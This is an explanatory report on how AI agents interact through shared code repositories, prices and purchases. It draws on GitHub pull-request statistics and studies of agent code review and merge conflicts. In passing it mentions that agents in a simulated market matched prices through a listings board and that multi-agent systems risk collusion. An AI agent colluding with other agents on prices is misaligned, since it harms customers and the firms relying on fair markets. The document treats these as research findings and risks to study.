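# AI agents interacting in shared codebases, markets and social platforms: current evidence and the effects of scale

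## What it means for AI agents to interact

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. A chatbot stops after answering a question, whereas an agent asked to "find out why the checkout page fails and fix it" opens the files, runs the program, reads the error message, changes a line and runs the program again. It continues until the page works or it gets stuck.

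Agents interact when the output of one changes what another does. This includes exchanging messages, but also editing a file that another agent later opens, or cutting a seller's price and causing a rival's agent to do the same. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups for *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government. As of mid-2026, they found few organisations that connect agents by design. But agents that work for different employees do interact through the documents, calendars and code that those employees share.

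### What an agent consists of

The part of an agent that produces text is the model, a large neural network whose internal settings normally stay fixed once training ends. In the university textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary software that assembles the model's input, reads its output, carries out any command it finds there (search this site, run that test, send this e-mail) and feeds the result back in for the next round. Reid and colleagues divide each round into three steps, plan, act and observe, and do not count a system without such a loop as an agent. They also caution that saying an agent "plans" means only that it produces output one would associate with planning if it came from a person, and does not imply human-like understanding or intent.

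The model's context is everything it receives in a given round. This includes the record of the steps so far, whatever the tools have returned, and the instructions, which may come from the company that runs the agent as well as from the user. The tools determine what the agent can access.

A model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to save notes and put the right ones back. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes an early method for doing this in a simulated town of agents. The program wrote every event that an agent perceived into a list. Before each action, it scored the entries on recency, importance and relevance. The recency score was multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the program last retrieved the entry. The model rated importance from 1 to 10 when the program stored the entry, and relevance measured how close the entry's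 meaning was to the present situation. The program scaled each score to run from 0 to 1, added the three, and passed the top entries to the model. The model did not see the other entries, so an agent could miss facts it needed. One character, for example, recalled that he meant to discuss politics at a party but could not say whether there was going to be a party.

Apart from some randomness in how a model picks each word, two copies of one model differ only in what people and circumstances feed into them. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists context, surrounding software and underlying model as the only things that differentiate one agent from another. If one copy is given a shopper's budget and shoe size, and another is given the shop's stock list and profit margins, the two end up on opposite sides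 of a sale. They have similar habits because they share an origin, but neither knows what the other is doing unless information passes between them.

### Messages, traces and prices

The most obvious way for agents to interact is by messaging each other directly. For example, a customer asks an agent to get a refund, and the agent writes to the retailer's customer-service agent, which looks up the order and replies. Reid and colleagues report that consumers' agents are starting to appear as "users" of services that companies run for their customers. These messages can be in plain English or follow a common format such as the Agent2Agent protocol. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) describes the protocol as intended to let agents on different platforms exchange information and delegate tasks.

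Agents also affect one another by changing a shared environment, meaning a repository, page, listing board or queue that several agents can read and change. Suppose two colleagues each have an AI assistant with access to the office calendar. One assistant books the last free meeting room on Thursday. The other finds the room taken and moves its own meeting to Friday. The assistants exchange no messages, and the second may be unable to tell whether a person or an agent made the booking. Biologists coined the word "stigmergy" for this kind of indirect coordination in social insects, and Reid and colleagues apply it to agents.

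The pull request is the most important trace in software work. Programmers keep a project in a repository, which stores the files and the history of every change. A contributor edits a separate copy, called a branch, and then opens a pull request, which proposes the change and shows it line by line against the current version. Reviewers comment, and someone with the authority to decide merges the change into the main version or closes the request without merging. If two pull requests alter the same lines, they conflict, and once one is merged, someone has to rework or abandon the other. Pull requests are also useful for studying agents because each leaves a dated record with an author and an outcome.

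The remaining channel is prices and offers. For example, if one online shop's agent cuts the price of a kettle by a euro overnight, a rival shop's agent that checks listings every hour can match the cut by morning. Reid and colleagues note that major retailers already run software that resets prices many times a day in response to competitors' live prices, although such software need not contain a language model. A price carries far less information than a message, but agents can still use it to coordinate. In a simulated market that Anthropic ran, agents that could not write to each other matched prices to the penny through a public listings board.

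### A tool, a team or a stranger

How well an interaction goes depends a good deal on the relationship between the agents. In the simplest arrangement, one agent calls another as a tool. For example, a coding agent splits a job into parts, starts a worker agent for each and collects the results, after which the relationship ends. Reid and colleagues describe customer-service systems in which a router agent passes each query to a specialist. This leaves little room for misunderstanding, because the specialist receives the entire original context and often only one agent is active at a time.

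Agents in a team under one owner interact more. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a software team with a planner, an executor and a reviewer. The reviewer may reject what the executor wrote, but all three serve one purpose, so the paper treats the team as the smallest unit that acts independently. Many agents working at once on one task, or on copies of the same task, form a swarm. Teams and swarms can still fail through confusion, but a single owner can then read all the logs, change the instructions or switch everything off.

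Agents that have different owners and meet as peers lack a common goal. Lee and colleagues point out that individual goals can still be identical. Two sellers' agents may both be instructed to maximise profit, which makes them opponents. The agents also have no hierarchy, since a buyer's agent cannot overrule a supplier's agent the way a planner can redirect an executor. An outside authority may govern them instead, such as a marketplace with terms of use or the maintainers of an open-source project, who decide what to merge. Reid and colleagues classify deployments by who governs them, from systems run by one organisation, through systems in which several organisations accept common rules, to open environments with no central authority, where they recommend that agents start from distrust.

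Perhaps the least obvious difficulty is that the two firms have no shared record. Each firm logs only what happens on its own systems, and neither can inspect the other's model or instructions. If the sender's agent uses "deadline" to mean the day the goods leave the warehouse and the receiver's agent takes it to mean the day they arrive, each acts correctly on its own interpretation, and nobody notices the mismatch until the delivery is late. The firms then have to cooperate to work out what went wrong and to reverse it, because the sender cannot recover a payment or data on its own once the other firm has received it.

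Anthropic's observations fit this ranking. Its researchers find that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble working with long-lived peers that have their own goals. The evidence for this trouble with peers comes from trials inside one company. In one trial, three copies of the same model received contradictory instructions about the same server. This reproduces conflicting goals reasonably well, but not the separate logs, contracts and legal departments of separate firms. Those could make the problems worse, though contracts could instead reduce them.

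### Patterns that no single agent shows

Emergent dynamics are patterns in a population that testing one member alone would not reveal. Even simple pricing rules can produce them. For example, one bookseller's agent might price a title 1 per cent below its rival to be the cheapest, while the rival's agent prices it 25 per cent above the first, perhaps because that shop holds no stock and would have to buy the book in. Tested against a competitor whose price is fixed, either agent immediately settles on a sensible price. When the two agents respond to each other, every full round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, so after ten rounds a €20 book costs nearly €170, although neither agent has malfunctioned.

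This is the reason for testing agents in groups. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) claims that collusion, cascading failures and information leaks between agents cannot be predicted from safety tests of single agents. Lee and colleagues make the weaker claim that collective behaviour cannot be reliably inferred from the individuals. This seems better, because anyone who knew both booksellers' rules could have worked out the result in advance. Nobody has a language model's rules written down, so in practice one has to run the group to see what happens. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the possible failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

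Some large-scale patterns are not emergent in this sense. If a thousand copies of a model all make the same mistake because it is built into the model, they do more damage than one copy would, but testing a single copy would have revealed the mistake.

### From rule-based agents to Smallville

Researchers studied populations of agents long before language models could drive them. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) dates the growth of interest within AI to the mid-1980s and gives the classical definition of an agent as an autonomous entity that perceives its environment and acts to achieve specified goals. Wikipedia's editing bots and the trading programs of the 2010 flash crash also meet that definition. Other researchers simulated populations to see how social outcomes arise from many small decisions, but the simulated individuals typically followed rules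 the researchers had specified, as *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) notes. Park and colleagues replaced the rules with a language model. They gave each of 25 characters in a town called Smallville a paragraph of biography, ran them all on GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and simulated two days of game time. At the start, one character, Isabella, intended to hold a Valentine's Day party, and another, Sam, intended to run for mayor. By the end, 13 of the 25 knew about the party and 8 about the candidacy, and the researchers traced each claim back to the conversation where the character had heard the news. Of the twelve guests who received Isabella's invitation, five came, three cited conflicting commitments, and four expressed interest but had never planned to go. These results come from a single short simulation, which took several days to run and cost thousands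 of dollars. The characters were also too agreeable; Isabella, for example, rarely rejected a suggestion, even when it didn't suit her. *Infected Smallville* (2025) has since reused the town with a newer model to study how a disease threat affects sociability. Lee and colleagues trace this line of research through a simulation with 10,000 agents, experiments on how agents arrive at shared conventions, and Moltbook, a social network whose members are agents.

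### Field records, staged trials and simulations

Smallville and Moltbook provide very different kinds of evidence. Moltbook provides a field record, which is data that agents leave behind in actual use, such as posts, pull requests or orders. The great strength of such data is that no researcher arranged the events. The drawback is that it records what agents did but usually not why. Lee and colleagues point out that readers cannot tell from Moltbook's public posts alone how much of the wording an agent chose and how much its user dictated.

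In a staged trial, researchers give working agents a task and real tools, and control the conditions. For example, Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend twelve hours building a text-based computer game, and varied the model, the number of agents and the instructions. The agents wrote real code, but not for a customer. This control lets researchers compare models, which field records rarely allow, but it also tends to make the agents more uniform than they would be elsewhere. Anthropic expects agents outside its laboratory to vary more because they will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claude models. The company was also testing its own products, so replication by outsiders would make the findings more credible.

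In a simulation, researchers also invent the world. The agents play townspeople, voters or shopkeepers, and no real goods are sold. Researchers can rerun a simulation with a different model or many more agents, though this costs money. They can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how often it operates among real firms or users. The line between a simulation and a staged trial is not always clear, and one publication may contain both. Anthropic's coding swarms were a staged trial, while its price-matching sellers traded in a simulated market with no real customers.

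## How many agents meet, and where the counts come from

In August 2026, Anthropic predicted that exchanges between agents "could plausibly exceed" those among people and those between people and agents. It gave no date or count, and the same report describes true multi-agent systems as "still in their infancy". Testing the prediction would require counting all three kinds of exchange in the same unit, and a count of exchanges between agents seems to be missing. Companies and researchers do publish field records of agents' output, mainly pull requests, orders and payments, which at least show where agents have become common enough to meet.

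### Pull requests on GitHub

Agent use is furthest along in software development. On GitHub, where developers store and share code, more than 40 per cent of pull requests in September 2026 began as agent drafts, up from 17 per cent in March, according to the platform's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026). EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports 110 million such pull requests in September, about six times the March number. A year earlier the monthly number was about 4 million, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka tsunamisi GitHub'ı vurdu* (2026), which cites the news site The Information, so it grew roughly 27-fold in twelve months.

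If the 110 million pull requests in which GitHub detected an agent were more than 40 per cent of September's total, that total was at most 275 million, and GitHub detected no agent in up to 165 million. The same calculation for March gives about 90 million. Pull requests with no detected agent may therefore have risen by as much as 80 per cent in six months. People may have opened that many more, but undetected agents would produce the same pattern and probably account for part of the rise.

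"Began with an agent's draft" is also a loose criterion, since a person may rewrite most of the draft before anyone merges it. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), the fullest account of the report, includes a much lower figure. GitHub sorted a sample of public repositories by industry and looked for pull requests that agents had created. The highest share, in construction, was about 9 per cent. The sample goes back to repositories from 2022, when there were hardly any coding agents, which must lower the share. Even so, the 40 per cent figure does not measure the proportion of code that agents write.

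Commits, which are saved sets of changes, are a worse measure than pull requests, because one pull request may contain a single commit or dozens. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* (2026) gives 1.4 billion commits for April, 2.9 billion for August and 7.4 billion for September, so September alone accounted for over a fifth of the year's 34.3 billion. Part of this increase may only reflect how often agents save. For example, Amplifying (2026), a research group that tracks coding agents, points out that Replit's coding agent makes checkpoint commits with each prompt.

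Comparisons between years also need care, because published totals for the same year can differ widely. Under30CEO's *Agentic Coding Boom* (2026) gives GitHub's totals as 12.9 billion commits for 2025 and 34.3 billion for 2026. But GitHub's previous annual report gave only about 1 billion for 2025, according to @IT's *「Pythonを抜いた」 いま最も使用されている言語とは GitHubの年次調査「Octoverse 2025」* (2025). That edition covered public repositories unless it stated otherwise, which probably explains most of the gap. Growth estimates therefore depend heavily on which 2025 total is used. In the spring, GitHub's chief operating officer put the pace at 275 million commits a week, or just over 14 billion a year, and DonanımHaber presented this as 14-fold growth. Measured against 12.9 billion, it is growth of about a tenth, and the larger increase came later in the year.

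### Counts from outside, and work that carries no mark

Other counts of agent pull requests are far lower than GitHub's. Microsoft's own *AI Diffusion* report shows a rise from 83,000 to 2.3 million in ten months, according to ETN's *Microsoftin data*. The higher figure seems to refer to early 2026, when GitHub was counting over 17 million a month. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) tracks public pull requests visibly marked as an agent's and found about 2.1 million in one week of late October, including 1.6 million from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That is roughly 9 million a month, a twelfth of GitHub's September figure.

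Private repositories, which received 81.5 per cent of all contributions in GitHub's 2025 data, explain some of the difference. If pull requests divide the same way, about 20 million of the 110 million were public, still twice Amplifying's count. Differing definitions and agent pull requests with no identifying mark presumably explain the rest.

Amplifying's percentages are also unstable. It found agent marks on 32.5 per cent of the pull requests it sampled up to late September, but on only 17.8 per cent of the 1,990 most recent ones on 1 December. This difference is weak evidence of a decline. GitHub averaged 3.5 million merges a day over the year, so 1,990 pull requests cover a few minutes of traffic, and the result may depend on which parts of the world were at work.

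Outsiders cannot watch coding agents at work, so they count the commits that carry an agent's mark. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of public repositories, treats a commit as AI-marked if its message or author e-mail carries the signature of one of seven coding agents. This method misses developers who switch the signature off or paste an agent's code into their own commits. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) searched an archive of 180 million repositories and found 1.13 million commits by GitHub's Copilot agent up to autumn 2025, against 28,154 under Claude Code's own account. The second figure covers only that account, so the gap may reflect how the products sign commits as much as how many they make. In the projects the study followed further, agents' share of commits, excluding conventional bots, rose from 1.6 per cent in December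 2025 to 6.7 per cent in March 2026.

The percentage of projects that use agents at all is higher, because a single marked commit can be enough for a project to count. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that between 15.85 and 22.60 per cent of 129,134 GitHub projects have adopted agents. Their companion paper, *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), describes repositories that range from a handful of agent commits to a majority. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) finds that agents are "already ubiquitous" in newly created projects and that many of these projects are built almost entirely by agents, although a significant amount of agent activity still goes undetected.

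Counts based on agent marks can also be too high. Robbes and colleagues warn that simple searches for these marks can return false positives, and a settings file for agents shows only that somebody prepared to use one. But developers have many reasons to leave a mark off and few to fake one, so the counts are probably too low overall.

Even with better detection, counts would depend on how researchers classify the activity. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, reanalysed Agents in the Wild, a public corpus of agent activity on GitHub, and collected the full pull-request history of each repository. They found that a trend could reverse under equally defensible choices. For example, agent pull requests get either more or less independent review than human ones, depending on whether the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer or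 as the author. The same choice affects counts of meetings between people and agents, because the developer's approval is a meeting only if the developer counts as a reviewer.

### How often one agent follows another

A rough calculation shows what GitHub's percentages could mean for Anthropic's prediction. It assumes that each pull request in a repository responds to the previous one, and that agents and people open them in random order. If agents open 17 per cent of pull requests, an agent follows an agent in about 3 per cent of cases (0.17 × 0.17). If agents open 40 per cent, an agent follows an agent in 16 per cent of cases, a person follows a person in 36 per cent, and 48 per cent are mixed. Pairs of agents would outnumber mixed pairs once agents opened more than two thirds of all pull requests, and would make up more than half of all pairs above about 71 per cent.

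Agents and people do not mix at random. If agents worked only in their own repositories, an agent would already follow an agent 40 per cent of the time. Both figures probably overstate real contact, because many successive pull requests are unrelated. @IT also reports that about 55 per cent of commits since June came from new repositories. Many of these repositories presumably have one developer, and an agent there may encounter only work from its own earlier sessions.

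The result also depends on excluding ordinary software. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* that each upload of code to GitHub can cause thousands of further reads by testing and scanning systems, and that GitHub's automation service ran 3.26 billion times in September. If exchanges like these counted, machines would have overtaken people long ago, even without language models.

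### Purchases: large multiples of very little

An agent-initiated purchase is an order that an agent places and pays for on a person's behalf. The late-2026 figures come from companies that handle payments, screen orders for fraud or take the orders. Forter, a fraud-prevention firm, publishes its figures in *Agentic BFCM* (2026), named after Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Inc. Russia (2026) and the news site COINTURK report the other companies' figures secondhand.

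| What the company counted | Growth | Level | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe: daily agent spending through its Link wallet | nearly 80-fold, early September to mid-November | undisclosed | Inc. Russia |
| Forter: agent orders on its merchant network, 26–30 November | 197-fold on the 2025 peak season | undisclosed | Forter |
| Accertify: agent orders at the retailers it examined | not given | at 55% of retailers, but well under 1% of purchases | COINTURK |
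| Uber: trips and orders in the last week of October | not given | about 500 of about 320 million | Inc. Russia |

The two companies with very fast growth don't disclose their level of agent activity, but their growth is compatible with the tiny levels the other two report. If agents placed one order in 100,000 last year and total orders stayed flat, 197-fold growth would bring their share to about 0.2 per cent. A wallet that handled $1,000 a day in September would need to handle only $80,000 a day in November to match Stripe's rise, about the value of 370 orders of Forter's average size.

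Growth multiples also vary widely when the starting base is small. COINTURK reports a 115-fold rise for Forter from Thanksgiving to Sunday, while Forter's own page gives 197-fold by the Monday. In late September, Stripe announced that the number of agent purchases through Link had risen 38-fold in a month, according to Exame's *Compras feitas por agentes de IA crescem 38 vezes em um mês* (2026). In the month to mid-November, spending only doubled. One figure counts purchases and the other dollars, but together they suggest that most of the 80-fold rise came in the first few weeks, as one would expect for a new service. Exame adds that the wallet works only in the United States and that the user approves each purchase, so even these orders involve a person.

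Black Friday offers a better test because figures exist for the whole market. Agent spending through Link was 95 per cent higher than on the previous Friday. Between the same two days, US online spending rose by about 245 per cent, from $3.8 billion to $13.1 billion, by Adobe's count. If Link is typical, agents' share of online spending fell by over 40 per cent. The analyst Eric Seufert, cited by COINTURK, also thought the increase in agent spending was weak for Black Friday.

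Accertify's 55 per cent includes any retailer that has received even one agent order, however many thousands of orders people place there. In its survey, 8 per cent of consumers had let an agent buy something for them. KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge* reports that Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, also arrived at about 8 per cent. The Paypers (2026) reports that Mastercard's chief executive told investors the numbers were not yet significant overall. All these firms sell products for this market and would gain from making it look big, so their agreement on a low level is fairly convincing. Uber's rate of one order in 640,000 is lower still, but a ride takes only a few taps to book and may be an unusually poor use for an agent. The level also depends on access, since some large retailers and banks restrict agents.

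The sums are much larger under a looser definition that counts sales AI "influenced", which can include a person buying something a chatbot recommended. Salesforce predicted that AI and agents would influence $75.8 billion of the $357 billion that shoppers worldwide spend online in the week around Black Friday, according to Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents*. That is 21 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent the previous year. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54 per cent of adults have used AI for some shopping task, but only 23 per cent trust it to handle transactions.

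The research firm eMarketer has forecast the missing level, but the published units are unreliable. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) reports the forecast for US online sales that agents complete from start to finish as $1.44 billion in 2026, $1.59 billion in 2027, $1.76 billion in 2028 and $2.17 trillion in 2030. The first three figures grow by about 11 per cent a year, and two more years at that rate would take 1.76 to 2.17, so all four numbers belong in the same unit and "trillion" looks like a misprint.

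The eMarketer series may instead cover all US online retail, in trillions but under the wrong label. Adobe's $3.8 billion for an ordinary Friday amounts to about $1.4 trillion over a year, and growth of 11 per cent fits a mature market better than one where wallet providers report 80-fold rises. However, if "trillion" is a misprint for "billion", the resulting $1.44 billion would be about 0.1 per cent of online sales, which agrees with Accertify. Only eMarketer's original series can settle this, and until then the printed forecast is weak evidence.

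### Payments of five cents

Agents also make payments on blockchains, mostly in tiny amounts. COINTURK, citing the data firm Allium, reports 68.3 million agent payments worth a total of $3.7 million in the third quarter of 2026. That averages 5.4 cents per payment. Forter's average agent order, at $218, is about 4,000 times as large. US shoppers spend $3.7 million online in under a minute and a half on an ordinary Friday.

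x402 is a protocol for small automatic payments. It lets an agent pay for an online service or a seller's goods without a person filling in a form. An agent that needs a thousand pieces of data can pay for each one separately, and one busy program could account for millions of payments. The number of payments is therefore a poor measure of how many agents there are or how much they accomplish. The average payment is also a poor guide to the typical one, because a few large payments may make up most of the total value.

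The choice of unit matters for Anthropic's prediction because agents can split a job into thousands of exchanges at almost no cost, whereas a person buys a sofa in one transaction. Agents could overtake people in the number of exchanges while handling a negligible share of the money, so any claim that they have overtaken people should include the unit.

### The missing count

Most of these records involve an agent on only one side. At shops that do not accept it, Link pays with a single-use virtual card, which the shop can process like any other card. Forter found that 20 per cent of agent orders in the week of 23 November used a commerce protocol, meaning a checkout designed for software. The other 80 per cent presumably went through pages designed for people. Digiday cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 30 per cent of senior marketing leaders had designed interfaces or workflows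 for agent transactions. A seller can offer such an interface without using an agent itself. Even if all of those companies used agents, and agents placed 1 per cent of orders, agents would meet agents in only about 0.3 per cent of purchases. The five-cent payments have software at both ends, but the recipient may be an ordinary web server that returns a file once the money arrives.

There is no count of the exchanges in which an agent acts on another agent's output, or of the equivalent exchanges for people. Payment companies would struggle to produce one because they may recognise the buyer's agent but cannot easily tell whether a language model answered it. Inside firms, an edit to a shared document or calendar may not show whether an agent made it. Moltbook is closer to a setting where only agents interact, but its membership figures count accounts rather than replies.

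GitHub could probably come closest to counting how often agents meet. It stores pull requests, review comments and later edits to the same lines, so it could count how often one agent reviews another's draft or rewrites what another wrote. According to @IT's account of GitHub's report, use of AI-assisted code review rose by more than 90 per cent in a year, but the account doesn't give how widely it was used.

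## Agents working on the same code

Suppose an online shop keeps its code on GitHub, and a developer asks an agent to add discounts to the checkout. The agent edits a few files and opens a pull request. A second agent reviews the change, the first revises it, and the developers merge it or abandon it. If they merge it, an agent adding refunds a month later has to build on it. Each step can fail, and because most steps leave a record on GitHub, researchers can count some of the failures.

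Most of the field studies use AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Its most-studied part contains 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, which users give to projects they like. These pull requests date from roughly the first seven months of 2025, so they come from older models and predate the 27-fold growth of the following year.

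### Writing the change

An agent that opens a large repository for a small job usually reads only part of it. For example, a shop's code may already have a function for rounding prices in a file the agent never opens, so the agent writes another. If someone later corrects only one of them, the two functions may round the same price differently.

Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, measured how often reviewers of agent pull requests refer to existing code outside the proposed change. A program checked 92,042 comments in 2,034 repositories, leaving out comments from bot accounts, and found that 6.5 per cent named a function, file or other item outside the change. In one such comment, a reviewer told the contributor that the project more commonly used a different function, defined in a file the agent had not touched. The program misses many such references, so the true share is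 probably higher. The odds that a comment contained such a reference were 1.35 times as high in a repository with ten times as many code files.

Pull requests by people in the same repositories showed a similar pattern, so agents may have no special difficulty here. But agents open many of their pull requests under the account of a developer who often works in the repository and can tell them where to look, so an agent without such a developer might do worse.

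### Review by another agent

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports who reviewed each of the 33,596 pull requests. Of these, 20,621 had no recorded review. Of the remaining 12,975, agents alone reviewed 7,625, people alone reviewed 1,316, and both reviewed 4,034, or 31.1 per cent (the paper's text misprints this as 40.34 per cent). Of all the pull requests, 84 per cent had no recorded review or were reviewed only by agents.

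This looks less alarming when compared with what happens to people's own work. Duma and colleagues also examined repositories that contained both kinds of pull request.

| Pull requests | Number | No recorded review | Agents only | People took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By agents, all popular repositories | 33,596 | 61.4% | 22.7% | 15.9% |
| By agents, repositories with both kinds | 9,616 | 28.9% | 41.0% | 30.1% |
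| By people, repositories with both kinds | 5,574 | 34.5% | 34.7% | 30.8% |

Within the same repositories, people took part in reviewing agents' work about as often as in reviewing each other's. The 84 per cent therefore seems to reflect how particular projects handle review more than neglect of agents' code.

The content of those reviews differed more. About 26 per cent of people's comments on agent pull requests were commands to an agent, for example to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6 per cent on pull requests by people. A developer who types such a command counts as taking part in the review but may not have judged the code. The records can also understate human review, because a maintainer can read a change closely and merge it without commenting. Duma and colleagues had to count such a change as unreviewed.

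Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) made the broadest count of agents reviewing agents' pull requests in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*. They searched public GitHub events from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 for the signatures and accounts of known coding agents, and identified 2.83 million agent pull requests. AI products reviewed 248,641 of these (8.8 per cent) at least once. The number reviewed rose from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to around 80,000 in the third. In the popular repositories that Duma and colleagues studied, agents reviewed about 35 per cent of agent pull requests, presumably because well-known projects install review tools more often.

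In most of these reviews, a product is checking its own work. The same product wrote and reviewed 208,145 of the pull requests, and Copilot accounts for 80 per cent of those. A different product reviewed 45,269, or 1.6 per cent of all the agent pull requests, and 4,773 had both kinds of review. There is no sign in the number of comments that products go easier on their own work. Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments per pull request on its own work and 1.49 on that of other products, while Codex left about 0.9 on both.

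That is weak reassurance, since the two groups of pull requests may differ in size and difficulty, and a long list of comments can still miss the serious bug. If the model that wrote the discount code treats a discount as applying after tax, a reviewer running on the same model may do so too. Even a reviewer from a different product may run on the same model. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose planting known defects in pull requests and comparing reviewers that share the author's model with reviewers that do not. This would directly test whether sharing a model weakens review, which GitHub's records cannot do. Their data also exclude human reviews, and some of the 248,641 pull requests probably had a human reviewer as well.

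### Revising it

The reviewing agent's comments then become input for the agent that wrote the change, unless the developer ignores them. Watanabe and colleagues, cited by Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, found that 45.1 per cent of merged Claude Code pull requests had required additional changes. A bad comment can make the code worse, and a useless one still takes time to read and answer.

*On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,416 comments that 29 reviewer bots left on 4,532 agent pull requests in AIDev. The language model GPT-5.1 scored each comment from 1 to 10, and its scores agreed closely with those of human annotators on a sample of 200. The comments averaged 8.7 for conciseness but only 6.9 for relevance to the code. Pull requests with more bot comments took longer to merge, and the comments on them were less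 relevant on average.

Fatima and colleagues call the volume of comments the primary driver of the delay, but their evidence doesn't establish this. The rank correlation is only 0.19, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and the analysis does not control for the size of the change. A large rewrite would attract more comments than a corrected typo and take longer to merge, even if the comments caused no delay. Making bots comment less may still be good advice, but an experiment that limited comments on only some pull requests would test it much better.

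### Merged or abandoned

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) found that maintainers of 489 popular Python repositories had merged 77 per cent of 9,428 closed agent pull requests by November 2025. The rate was 90 per cent for Codex and 38 per cent for Devin. Codex does not necessarily write better code, because the products may differ in when they open a pull request. If one lets its user discard a poor attempt first and another opens the pull request straight away, the second will have more rejections on record. The kind of work also matters. Maintainers usually merged changes to documentation and build settings, but they less often merged changes that needed more knowledge of the system, such as new functions.

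An agent's pull request can be rejected even when its code is correct. Farrag reports that Ehsani and colleagues annotated rejected agent pull requests by hand and found that most failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or their builds or tests failed. Duplicates are a failure of coordination. If two developers each ask an agent to add discount codes to a shop, both agents may do a good job, but the shop needs only one of the results.

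Changes that do not duplicate each other can still interfere with each other. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists four kinds of interference distinguished in research on merging, including textual conflicts, syntactic interference and build interference. In a textual conflict, two changes alter the same lines. Syntactic interference makes the combined file invalid code, for example by leaving an unmatched bracket. In build interference, the file is valid but the program no longer compiles, perhaps because one agent renamed a function that another agent's new code calls.

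Semantic interference is the hardest kind to notice. Suppose one agent changes the shop to store prices in cents instead of euros, while another adds a discount of 5, meaning five euros. The edits are in different files, they merge cleanly, and the program runs, but customers get five cents off. Git, the version-control software that GitHub uses, detects only textual conflicts by itself. People find the other kinds when they build the program, run a test that covers the case, or receive a complaint.

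*AgenticFlict* (2026), a dataset of merge conflicts in agent pull requests, shows that conflict rates differ considerably between agents, particularly between Copilot and Codex. Most conflicts are small but a few are very large, so a typical conflict may take little effort to resolve while the largest ones account for most of the work.

### Building on it later

A merged change may still need repair. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 4,505 merged agent pull requests in AIDev repositories with at least 500 stars. For 22.9 per cent of them, a later bug fix that edited at least one of the same files was merged within 30 days, but most of these fixes only happened to touch the same file. Human annotators and a language model compared the pull requests with the later fixes and judged that 4.5 per cent of all the pull requests had received a fix for the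 specific change they made.

Over the period with data on both groups, 3.7 per cent of agents' merged pull requests needed such a fix, against 2.3 per cent of people's. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.10 to 2.39, so the difference could be large or very small.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues looked for commits that introduced bugs and found a more favourable result. They compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number by people. The agents' pull requests were about as likely to contain such a commit, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The two results can both be right. One study covers only Python and continues into November 2025, while the other compares agents with people only up to June. They also measure different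 things, since a follow-up fix requires someone to notice the bug and open a pull request. A developer who promptly sends an agent back to fix a bug will therefore produce more recorded fixes than one who leaves it in place.

The same agent opened 69.6 per cent of the 263 verified fixes, people opened 27.4 per cent, and other agents or bots opened 3 per cent. "The same agent" here means the same product. The Codex session that repairs the discount code in May usually has no information about the April session beyond what is in the repository. A pull request also counts as the agent fixing its own work even if a developer found the bug and told the agent what to do.

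Explicit links between pull requests show a similar pattern. *Humans Integrate, Agents Fix* (Khemissi, Chouchen and colleagues, 2026) found 2,010 references to the 33,596 pull requests in AIDev's popular repositories. Agents made 88 of these references, 84 of them to earlier work by the same product. Sixty-eight per cent of the agents' references were made to fix, revert or retire the earlier change. In a sample of 125 references by people, 41 per cent were made for these purposes, and people more often extended what the agent had written.

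So only four references connected one product's work to another's. This count understates how much agents depended on each other, because an agent that edits a file normally doesn't mention who wrote the earlier lines. The refund agent can rely on the discount code, and inherit its errors, without creating a reference. Khemissi and colleagues also found signs of AI assistance in over half of the references they attribute to people, so some of those may have been an agent's work.

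### Up to 80 agents building a game

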